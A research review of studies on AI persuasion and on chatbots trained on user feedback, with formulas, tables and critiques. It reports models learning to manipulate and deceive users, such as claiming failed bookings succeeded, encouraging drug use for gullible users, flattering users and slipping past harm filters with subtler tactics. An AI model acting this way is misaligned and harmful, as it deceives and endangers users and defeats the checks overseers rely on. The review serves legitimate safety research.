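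Each person rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for it, then rated it again. The 707 positions were politically balanced. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group gave ratings without a persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points. In the last of the three studies, the effect was about 8.6 points for the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

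### Choosing the most persuasive reply

In the first study, the models had instructions to persuade but no training in it. That study gave Hackenburg and colleagues 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o to use as training data, each with a record of how the person's opinion had changed. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on these conversations to predict belief change from the conversation so far. This copy is a reward model trained on measured changes of opinion instead of choices between two answers, so participants didn't have to like a reply, or even notice that it had influenced them, for its effect to be recorded.

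In the later studies, a language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. The language model itself did not change, whereas standard RLHF would have used the scores to retrain it.

Selection is weaker than retraining because it can choose only from replies the model already writes. With 12 candidates, it can make any given reply at most 12 times as likely as before. A reply that the model writes one time in five will appear among the candidates 93% of the time, but one that it writes one time in a thousand will appear only 1.2% of the time, however highly the reward model rates it. Retraining has no such limit. A policy trained hard against the same reward model might become much more persuasive, or it might learn to exploit the reward model's errors, and these experiments don't show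 which would happen.

The team did fine-tune small models, but the gain in persuasiveness came from selecting their replies. This distinction is easy to miss in the University of Oxford's announcement of the results, in which Hackenburg said that small models can be "fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems".

A simple formula shows what determines that gain. Suppose that the candidates' true persuasiveness and the reward model's scores both follow bell curves. Then choosing the highest-scoring of $k$ candidates improves the reply, on average, by

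$$\text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma\,m_k$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true persuasiveness, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and true persuasiveness. The factor $m_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. Going from 12 to 20 candidates therefore increases the gain by only about 15%, while doubling $\rho$ doubles it.

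Robustness would help a propagandist here. One person's change of opinion is a very noisy label, because it depends on the topic, the person's mood and how carefully they moved the slider, as well as on the reply. A reward model that is more robust to this noise would have a higher $\rho$, and the replies it selects would be more persuasive.

### How much the reward model added

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the reward model on two open models, the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. Some participants talked to a model with both methods, and others to a model with neither. The team also tried the reward model on frontier models, the most capable commercial systems of the time, and tested several other ways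 to increase persuasion.

| Change | Effect before the change (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | +2.32 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | about 7 | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | +0.63 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 8.3 | +2.29 |
| Personalization | 8.5 | +0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training (predicted) | 10.6 | +1.59 |

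Supervised fine-tuning may have failed because of the same noise. A participant's opinion can change a lot because the model argued well or because the participant was easy to persuade, and training only on the successful conversations doesn't distinguish the two. The reward model learned from both successes and failures, and from about six times as many conversations.

According to the paper's abstract, post-training, meaning any training after a model has learned to predict text, increased persuasiveness by "as much as 51%". This figure is the best case and most likely describes the smaller Llama model. That model's persuasive effect was 5.92 points without the reward model and, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, about 9 points with it, a rise of roughly half. The average gain for the two open models was 32%.

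With the reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. However, the reward model that selected the small model's replies was a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service. Anyone copying the experiment would need a capable model to select replies as well as a small model to generate them.

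The commercial models gained much less from the reward model. It made no detectable difference in the second study (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies (a smaller $\sigma$ in the formula above), which leaves the reward model less to choose between.

These results help show whether preference learning gives a propagandist more than a well-written prompt would. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence increased its persuasiveness about as much as using a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the prompt result averages over many more models. The reward model would add little for someone who already has a cooperative frontier model, but it could add about 3 points for someone restricted to a small open model.

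Collecting the data also took more than 8,400 hours of participants' time (56,283 conversations at nine minutes each), or about four years of full-time work. If a more sample-efficient method needed only a tenth of the labels, as Asghari and colleagues found with a simulated rater, this would fall to about 840 hours, which a small campaign group could afford.

A change in OpenAI's own post-training made a larger difference than the reward model did. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. OpenAI's methods are secret, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the increase came from preference learning, or whether anyone there intended it.

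Personalization added less than a point with every method the researchers tried, including giving the reward model each person's age, politics and stated reasons. Earlier work had suggested a much larger effect. In one trial with 900 people, GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81% higher odds of persuading them than a human debater without that information. Because the persuader and the information both differed, that comparison can't show how much the information alone contributed.

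### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The two sets agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.84. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not.

Accuracy usually fell where persuasion rose. The reward model lowered the share of the open models' claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. The updated GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than its predecessor. When researchers told it to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, raised accuracy by 4.9 points and hardly changed persuasion.

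The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. More likely, making more claims makes a model more persuasive and also leads it to make more mistakes.

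That explanation fits the prompts better than the reward model. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The reward model led the open models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added. It was probably also selecting for something else, such as claims that answered the person's own objections.

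Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the combined effect of all these methods by using a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations most likely to persuade. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who had started out opposed. They contained an average of 22.5 factual claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

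### A trial that retrained the model

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used preference data to retrain the model itself, which Hackenburg and colleagues had not done. They analysed results from 835 US residents. Each participant read a text on each of ten disputed questions, such as whether the US should enlarge the Supreme Court and whether it should keep the penny. Participants rated their agreement before and after reading, and could not reply to the text.

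Each participant read texts from only one source. A control group read a single neutral sentence on each topic. The others read arguments tailored to their profiles and written by either GPT-4 or one of three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first version had no training in persuasion, the second had supervised training on persuasive arguments, and the third had the same supervised training followed by preference optimization.

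The preference data came from an earlier experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which people rated a claim before and after reading an argument for it. Dalmiere and colleagues looked for pairs of arguments for the same claim where one had moved its reader clearly further than the other. They then used identity preference optimization, a variant of direct preference optimization, which minimises the following loss:

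$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is the claim, $y_w$ is the more persuasive argument and $y_l$ is the less persuasive one. The policy being trained is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The difference between the two logarithms measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the more persuasive argument. The loss is smallest when this difference equals the fixed target $1/(2\tau)$ and rises beyond it, whereas the pairwise loss in ordinary direct preference optimization keeps falling as the difference grows.

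| Source of the texts | Average change in opinion | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 0.056 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 | d = −0.01 against the neutral sentence |
| Llama without persuasion training | 0.103 | |
| Llama with supervised persuasion training | 0.178 | d = 0.30 against the row above |
| Llama with supervised training and preference optimization | 0.185 | d = 0.03 against the row above |

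The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Supervised training had a modest but statistically significant effect (p = 0.006), and the study detected no effect from preference optimization (p = 0.81).

Taken at face value, this reverses the earlier result. Dalmiere and colleagues found that supervised training helped and preference data did not, while Hackenburg and colleagues found the opposite.

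### Why the two studies differ

The study's small size is part of the answer. Only 175 people read texts from the supervised model and 176 from the one with preference optimization. Based on the published averages, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two models runs from about −0.05 to 0.06. The supervised model's advantage over the neutral sentence was 0.12. If preference optimization had increased this by a third, as the reward model did for the open models on average, the gain would have been 0.04, well within the interval. A study of this size would detect a gain that small less than a third of the time. An increase of half, like the one for the small Llama model, would have been about 0.06, at the edge of the interval. Dalmiere and colleagues warn that their result does not show that the two models are equally persuasive.

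Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that the preference data may also have contained little that was new. They drew their pairs from the same collection of arguments they had used for supervised training, so the model had probably already learned much of what it could learn from them. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, had data from tens of thousands of conversations on hundreds of issues, and their reward model added as much to models with supervised training as to models without it.

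The optimization method matters too. The reward model scored 12 new replies to a particular person at a particular point in a conversation. Preference optimization instead trained the model in advance, using arguments on other topics. Dalmiere and colleagues also chose the training settings by asking another language model whether the outputs were coherent or gibberish. This guards against a broken model, but it can't distinguish a setting that made the model more persuasive from one that hardly changed it.

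Finally, a conversation gives a model more chances to persuade than a static text does. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. In a conversation, a reward model can also select a new reply at every turn, based on how the person responded.

The supervised results are harder to reconcile. In the British study, the comparison model was an ordinary chatbot instructed to persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues instead compared their supervised model with one from an earlier training stage, which had already changed the model's behaviour in other ways. Some of the improvement they found may therefore have come simply from teaching the model to write a proper argument.

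In the American study, GPT-4's tailored arguments were no more persuasive than a single neutral sentence, which is another reason for caution. In the British study, by contrast, a short message by GPT-4o had a clear effect on people who could not reply to it. Either the prompt for GPT-4 was poor or the American study was not very sensitive to persuasion. The American study was also not preregistered, and its data violated an assumption of the planned analysis because the effect of training depended on participants' initial opinions.

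For these reasons, the British study is much stronger evidence that preference data can make a model more persuasive. But the American study shows that a quick round of preference optimization on a borrowed dataset may achieve nothing. Neither study tested full RLHF, the subject of the 2020 warning.

Developers need not pay participants for their training data. Dalmiere and colleagues describe a 2024 project by Singh and colleagues that began with 180 million promotional tweets. The researchers found 1.57 million pairs of similar tweets that the same author had posted close together but that received very different numbers of likes. They trained a model to explain why one tweet had done better, then used the explanations to train a smaller model. Likes are a poor measure of persuasion, but they are already recorded for every post. Other researchers replace the human audience with a simulated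 one.

### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) counted how often a model used unfair tactics, which none of the trials above did. It reports nine experiments for Google, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers instructed an existing model, Gemini 3 Pro, but did not train it to persuade, so the experiments show what a model can do before anyone optimises it for persuasion.

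Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Some talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was instructed to use specific manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had the same hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive them or invent information. A control group read one-sided arguments on cards.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity to manipulate from its efficacy. Propensity is the share of replies that contain at least one of eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. They used a language model to detect the tactics, but only in the policy conversations. Efficacy is how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour compared with the control group.

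When instructed to manipulate, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies. Without that instruction, it still did so in 8.8% of replies, even though it had been told not to deceive anyone.

Instructing the model to manipulate people usually made little difference. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the investment task, the manipulative version was better at strengthening beliefs that people already held, but no better at reversing their beliefs or getting them to invest money. It had a clearer advantage in the health task, where more people switched to the other supplement. In that task, the version without the instruction strengthened existing preferences less than the cards did.

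Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. The model might also have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

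If the pattern is real, training on belief change would reinforce whichever tactics worked on the people in the training data and discourage the others, so the model would not become more manipulative in every way. A safety test that counted guilt trips might show an improvement while the model got better at changing minds. The reverse could also happen, since a model may use many manipulative tactics with little success. This matters for rules that define manipulation by the harm it causes.

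Results also varied by country, with participants in India differing significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A reward model trained on British volunteers might therefore work less well elsewhere. Someone running a campaign would need new data for each audience, and sample-efficient methods would reduce that burden too.

### Votes, purchases and lasting beliefs

Average agreement can rise by 9 points without anyone changing sides, for example if everyone's rating of a policy moved from 30 to 39. A 9-point rise therefore doesn't mean that 9% of voters were won over. Some people may also move the slider out of politeness, or because they have just heard only one side.

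The effects fade, although they do not disappear. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their first study again after a month.

| Form of persuasion | Effect at once (points) | Effect after a month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o, first topic | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o, second topic | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Message written by GPT-4o | 6.1 | 3.0 |

After a month, the conversation had lost nearly all of its advantage over the static message. This follow-up took place before the reward model existed, so there is no evidence on how long the additional 2.3 points from the reward model last. Dalmiere and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after people read the texts.

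Akbulut and colleagues came closer to measuring real behaviour. They asked people to sign a petition, donate part of a bonus of about £3, or give up some of the bonus for a trial of a supplement. The charities and supplements did not exist, but participants thought they did. These choices are better evidence than a rating on a slider, but giving up a few pounds of unexpected money is very different from giving up savings. Researchers also can't ethically test the cases that matter most, where people are talked into seriously harming themselves.

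The biggest difference between these experiments and a real campaign is that participants were paid to take part, whereas voters can close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues think that getting people's attention may be the most important limit on AI persuasion outside the laboratory, because the long, detailed conversations that work best are also the hardest to get people to have. If 1% of an electorate had such a conversation, a reward model that added 2.3 points would shift the electorate's average opinion by about 0.02 points. Opponents in a real campaign would also be trying to persuade the same voters.

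This obstacle is much smaller for a company whose chatbot people already use every day. Its users start the conversations, often come back, and may not know that the model serves any purpose beyond answering them.

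## Training experiments in which manipulation appears unasked

Hackenburg and colleagues set out to make their models persuasive. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings usually wants people to like the product, but in theory this training can lead to feedback gaming. Since 2024, several teams have tested whether feedback gaming appears in practice when nobody asks for it.

### Training on thumbs-up from simulated users

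Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the most direct test. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate the conversations. The training algorithm made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. They repeated the process with each updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

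The algorithm was a repeated version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from ratings of single answers instead of comparisons between two answers. This suits companies, because users normally see one answer and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| Setting | The user's situation | What tends to earn a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to give in to a temptation, such as drugs, violence or theft | Support for giving in | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
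| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user going ahead, because the simulated user then enjoys it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
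| Politics | Asks about a disputed issue in a way that reveals an opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Williams and colleagues did not think this outcome was inevitable, because KTO can find better-rated replies only if the model happens to write them, and safety training had often discouraged the best-rated ones. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

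In the therapy setting, the researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. This reasoning almost never stopped it from giving harmful advice. The model usually justified the advice as good for the user, even when this meant misreading the conversation, so someone checking the reasoning for malice would usually have found concern for the user instead. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answer, however.

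### Why a few exploitable users can be enough

Many people in real therapy conversations would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement, so Williams and colleagues split their simulated users into two groups. Users described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement, while those described as independent rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising everyone else properly. The same result appeared when the descriptions differed in other ways, without calling anyone gullible.

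A simple calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Let $p$ be the share of exploitable users. Suppose that a harmful reply, compared with good advice, raises the rating by $g$ for exploitable users and lowers it by $l$ for everyone else. If a model treats all users alike, switching to harmful replies changes its average rating by

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,l,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $l/(g+l)$. If $g$ and $l$ are equal, harmful replies pay only when more than half of users are exploitable. But a model that can recognise exploitable users can save the harmful replies for them. Its average rating then rises by $p\,g$, which is positive however small the group is.

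Many chatbots know much less about their users than this. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the model can't see what each user wants. They used RLVER, a published training environment in which simulated users talk about personal problems and the users' emotional reactions are the reward. In RLVER, 24.6% of users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from 0 to 50% and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on each mix.

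Researchers tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Other language models then labelled each of the trained models' replies by whether it cleared the poster without naming any fault.

Before training, the model cleared 34% of the posters who were at fault. Training without any validation-seekers hardly changed this, but every additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points. Zhang and colleagues used two standard measures to find out whether the model had become worse at recognising fault or merely more lenient:

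$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the share of blameless posters whom the model clears, $F$ is the share of at-fault posters whom it clears, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher $d'$ means that the model separates the two groups better, and a lower $c$ means that it clears people more readily. The untrained model cleared 61% of blameless posters and 34% of at-fault posters, which gives a $d'$ of 0.69 and a $c$ of 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers by 50 points lowered $c$ by 0.46 and raised $d'$ slightly, by 0.12. Together, these changes imply that the model would clear about 79% of blameless posters and 50% of at-fault posters, making it much more lenient with both groups though still able to tell them apart.

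Asking the model for honesty barely reduced the effect of training. Training increased its approval of at-fault posters by 11 points when they asked to be told directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no such request.

A minority of users could change how the model treated everyone because the model rarely challenged users during training, so the rewards seldom favoured candour. This corresponds to a small $l$ in the calculation above. If $l$ is a tenth of $g$, harmful replies increase the average reward once about 9% of users are exploitable.

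When the researchers revealed each user's goal during training, the results looked like those of Williams and colleagues. The model cleared at least 96% of people who wanted validation, whatever they had done, and became stricter with everyone else. What a chatbot knows about its users may therefore determine who is harmed. If it knows nothing about them, it may lower its standards for everybody. Remembering earlier conversations gives it more clues about whom it can exploit.

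This is the closest thing to a recent replication of the 2024 result, although Qwen2.5 is itself a 2024 model and the users were again simulated. Zhang and colleagues also tested publicly released models trained for empathy. Five of the six usable ones were more likely than their original models to tell at-fault posters who had asked for honesty that they were not at fault. The largest increase was from 30% to 64%. The researchers had predicted that two particular models would show the effect, but only one clearly did. The released models also differ from their original models in several ways, so the mix of users may not be the cause.

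### Safeguards that helped and safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm, one of which was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This made little difference in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer although the problem remained.

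The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, a five-point harmfulness scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best.

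In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This gets past the filter because the question could be innocent. It is arguably worse for users than a false confirmation, because they would eventually discover that they had no ticket, but may never learn that the tool failed if they abandon the trip.

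In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases it let through. A filter that looks accurate when judged one conversation at a time can therefore still leave enough borderline material for the model to learn harmful behaviour.

Standard safety tests would not have revealed the problem either. Training often hardly changed scores for flattery and toxicity, even when every simulated user was exploitable, and it made no difference to them when only 2% were. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in a common sycophancy benchmark. Their Qwen models stayed within about 4 points of their original scores on it, while the models' approval of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points.

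Williams and colleagues think developers may need to inspect conversations like those the model trained on, since harmful behaviour may appear only with certain users. Outside auditors usually can't do this because they have no access to the training data.

### Competing for customers, voters and likes

Companies and campaigns also learn from whether people choose their message over a rival's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how such competition affects models. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The prompts told the models to be appealing but stay faithful to the source.

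For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played the readers, each with a short character sketch. One of the two published examples is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In plain selection, the model learns to imitate the message that most readers preferred. Text feedback also trains it to predict what the readers thought:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)\Big]$$

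Here $a$ is the source material, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two messages, $m_y$ is the winner, and $t_i$ is what reader $i$ wrote about the messages. $\lambda$ is the weight on the readers' comments, which El and Zou set to 1. If $\lambda$ is 0, only plain selection remains.

The gains were modest. With text feedback, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. Its sales pitches barely improved, winning 50.5% of the time. Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of the time and its campaign statements 54.9%.

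El and Zou then had GPT-4o check 1,024 new messages of each kind for problems. People labelled a sample of 100 messages and agreed with GPT-4o on 88.

| Share of messages with the problem | Model | Before training | Plain selection | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
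| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Elections: "disinformation" | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Social media: "disinformation" | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The best-known figure from this study, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. Llama produced fewer such posts after the same training, down from about 80 to 57, but still more than Qwen.

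The word "disinformation" is also misleading here. The check tested only whether a message contained figures missing from the source, so it would count a harmless "three reasons to vote" and miss a lie that contained no numbers. In El and Zou's example, a post put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article gave it as at least 78.

Some of the study's headline comparisons combine results from different models. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist language. The vote gain came from Llama with text feedback, but the other two increases came from Qwen with plain selection, whose vote share rose only 2.4 points.

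The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the readers only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, misrepresentation and populist language still increased on average, but unsupported figures in campaign statements did not. Encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

Small changes like these can have other causes. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored one set of model outputs with different AI judges and scoring rules, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. El and Zou scored every model the same way, so that variation casts more doubt on their absolute rates than on the changes. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse even when the data are harmless, which is a bigger concern. After Gupta and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on unpopular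 tastes in art and design, 5.88% of its coherent answers to test questions were misaligned.

El and Zou could have tested for this by training a model on messages chosen at random, but they report no such comparison. Zhang and colleagues ran a suitable control by training their Qwen model without validation-seekers, and it stayed at its original level. They also repeated their training runs, with widely varying results. When half of the users sought validation, two otherwise identical runs raised approval of at-fault posters who had asked for honesty, one by 11 points and the other by 21. El and Zou repeated only the scoring, so it is hard to know how much of a one-point change is due to chance.

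One result was also checked with people. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the rate among simulated customers.

This is good evidence that the gain was not just a quirk of the simulated customers. But the published p-value of 0.00016 overstates the strength of this evidence, because the calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, even though they came from 38 people judging the same 49 pairs. If a fifth of the variation in choices was due to which pair people saw, the result would no longer be statistically significant.

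The test also doesn't show that the products sold because of deception. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the trained model's 49 descriptions would have been misleading, so the model must have won most of its extra choices with descriptions that would have passed the check.

### Whether training misleads human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a widely cited study, tested whether people became worse at spotting the mistakes of two 7-billion-parameter models after the models were trained with ordinary RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it, and the other wrote computer programs.

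For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded any that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This was meant to imitate a hurried evaluator, since people checking programs in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests on average.

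The evaluators were 35 freelancers experienced in reading and question-answering and 10 students of computing or electronic engineering. They had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

| What the model trained on | Rise in evaluators' approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
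|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, with general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, with the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. In the worst case, evaluators judging between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. After RLHF, the question-answering model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

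Later work has seriously weakened these findings. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages contained too little information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passages, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

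The training therefore gave the question-answering model little chance to answer correctly and did not reward correct answers. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then reran the version with general chatbot preferences, using a newer Llama model, written reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore seems to have depended both on the missing text and on the older model or another detail of the setup.

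Wen and colleagues defended the omission of the passages as realistic, because people with little time cannot check long sources either. This is a reasonable point about many rating jobs, but the paper had presented its setup as standard RLHF without mentioning the omission, and its own evaluators could consult the passage.

The critique is also incomplete, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming result is the least damaged, although about a third of the problems were cut short in that experiment too, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

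The question-answering results now seem to show what happens when neither the model nor its reward model can check the facts. Models can be trained under these conditions in practice, but the results are not good evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The correction also gives some support to the claim that better methods improve safety, because the same kind of training made the model more accurate once it and the reward model had the information they needed.

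### Are simulated users built to be exploited?

A critic could object that Williams and colleagues wrote instructions that led simulated users to reward bad behaviour, then found that the model behaved badly. They concede that the simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting, and they call the advice setting unrealistic.

They mainly reply that exploitable users need not be common, because training can find an exploitable pattern in real ratings even if only a small minority of users show it. They expect some such users for ordinary reasons: people enjoy validation, rate advice before its bad consequences appear, and can't see everything a chatbot does. They add that repeatedly deploying a manipulative model to real people would be expensive and perhaps unethical.

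This reply is more convincing for the booking result than for the therapy result. Real customers can't see that a booking tool has failed either, so almost anyone might give a false confirmation a good rating. The therapy result depends on some people in trouble reliably rewarding encouragement to harm themselves or others. That is plausible, but a simulation can't show how many such people exist or whether their ratings are consistent enough to learn from.

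Real users also have defences that simulated ones lack. They can look things up, ask a friend, complain a week later or stop using the product. El and Zou suggest that training on real feedback might produce less misalignment, since people with outside knowledge could penalise invented facts.

Williams and colleagues also cited the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people. They argued that it was probably a conservative estimate, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it but can pick up clues about a user during a conversation. That support is now much weaker because of criticism, some of it from Carroll, who jointly led the work with simulated users.

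Chandna and colleagues accept the underlying risk, and say that training on users' feedback has already led production systems to mislead people. A 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of a deployed model that flattered its users. Their doubts are about training on feedback from paid annotators, who have instructions and no personal stake in the answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested one version of the objection by replacing the simulated users' emotional reactions with ratings from a separate language model. This model read the whole conversation but was not told what the user wanted, and its instructions did not mention agreement. When half of the users sought validation, approval of at-fault posters who had asked for honesty rose by 13 points more than when none did, compared with 17 points under the original reward. Leniency can therefore emerge even when users are not asked for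 their approval. But the conversation still showed how pleased the users sounded, so the ratings probably reflected the same preference indirectly.

### What a stronger optimizer would do

Williams and colleagues used KTO as a stand-in for better future algorithms. They attribute the manipulation to imperfect feedback rather than to weaknesses in KTO, and they expect more powerful optimizers to make the manipulation more effective. In preliminary tests, they got similar results from a variant of expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly learns from its own best-rated conversations.

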